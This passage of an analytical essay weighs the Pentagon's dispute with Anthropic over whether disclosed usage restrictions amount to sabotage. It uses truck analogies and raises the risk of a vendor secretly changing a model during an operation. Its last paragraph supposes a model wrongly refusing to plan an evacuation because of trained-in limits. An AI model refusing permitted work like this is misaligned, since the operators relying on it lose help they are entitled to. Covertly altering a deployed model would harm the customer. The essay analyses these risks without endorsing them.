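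Whether a vendor's built-in limits fit the term depends largely on whether the buyer knows about them. Suppose one supplier sells the army trucks that cannot go faster than 80 kilometers per hour, and the contract says so. Another secretly programs its trucks to slow down near a certain border. The army can refuse to buy the first truck, or use it only where 80 is fast enough. Only the second supplier has done anything that "sabotage" or "maliciously" would normally describe. Classifying by effect would put the two trucks together, since both may arrive late. Anthropic's restrictions resemble the first supplier's speed limit. They were also terms of use, which set out what the customer may do but do not by themselves make the software refuse.

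The government's better argument concerned what Anthropic might do later. A vendor that secretly changed a model during an operation would come much closer to meeting both definitions, although lawyers could still dispute whether a domestic company is "an adversary" under the first definition. The argument needs evidence that the vendor could make such a change and that it might. Engineers can check whether it could by examining who has access to the model and who approves updates. Public disagreement is weak evidence that it might, since a company planning to sabotage its customer would have little reason to announce its objections first.

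The Pentagon could have avoided unwanted restrictions by buying from another company. The designation also restricted other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, while Anthropic maintained that the law applied only to work on Pentagon contracts.

Limits trained into a model are less exact than a speed limiter. A model trained to refuse help with certain attacks might also refuse to plan an evacuation if the request mentioned the same roads and weapons. The vendor would have disclosed the limit but not intended that refusal, and might be as surprised as the operators. The refusal would be an accident. The army could look for such refusals by testing the model on evacuation plans before it needed one.
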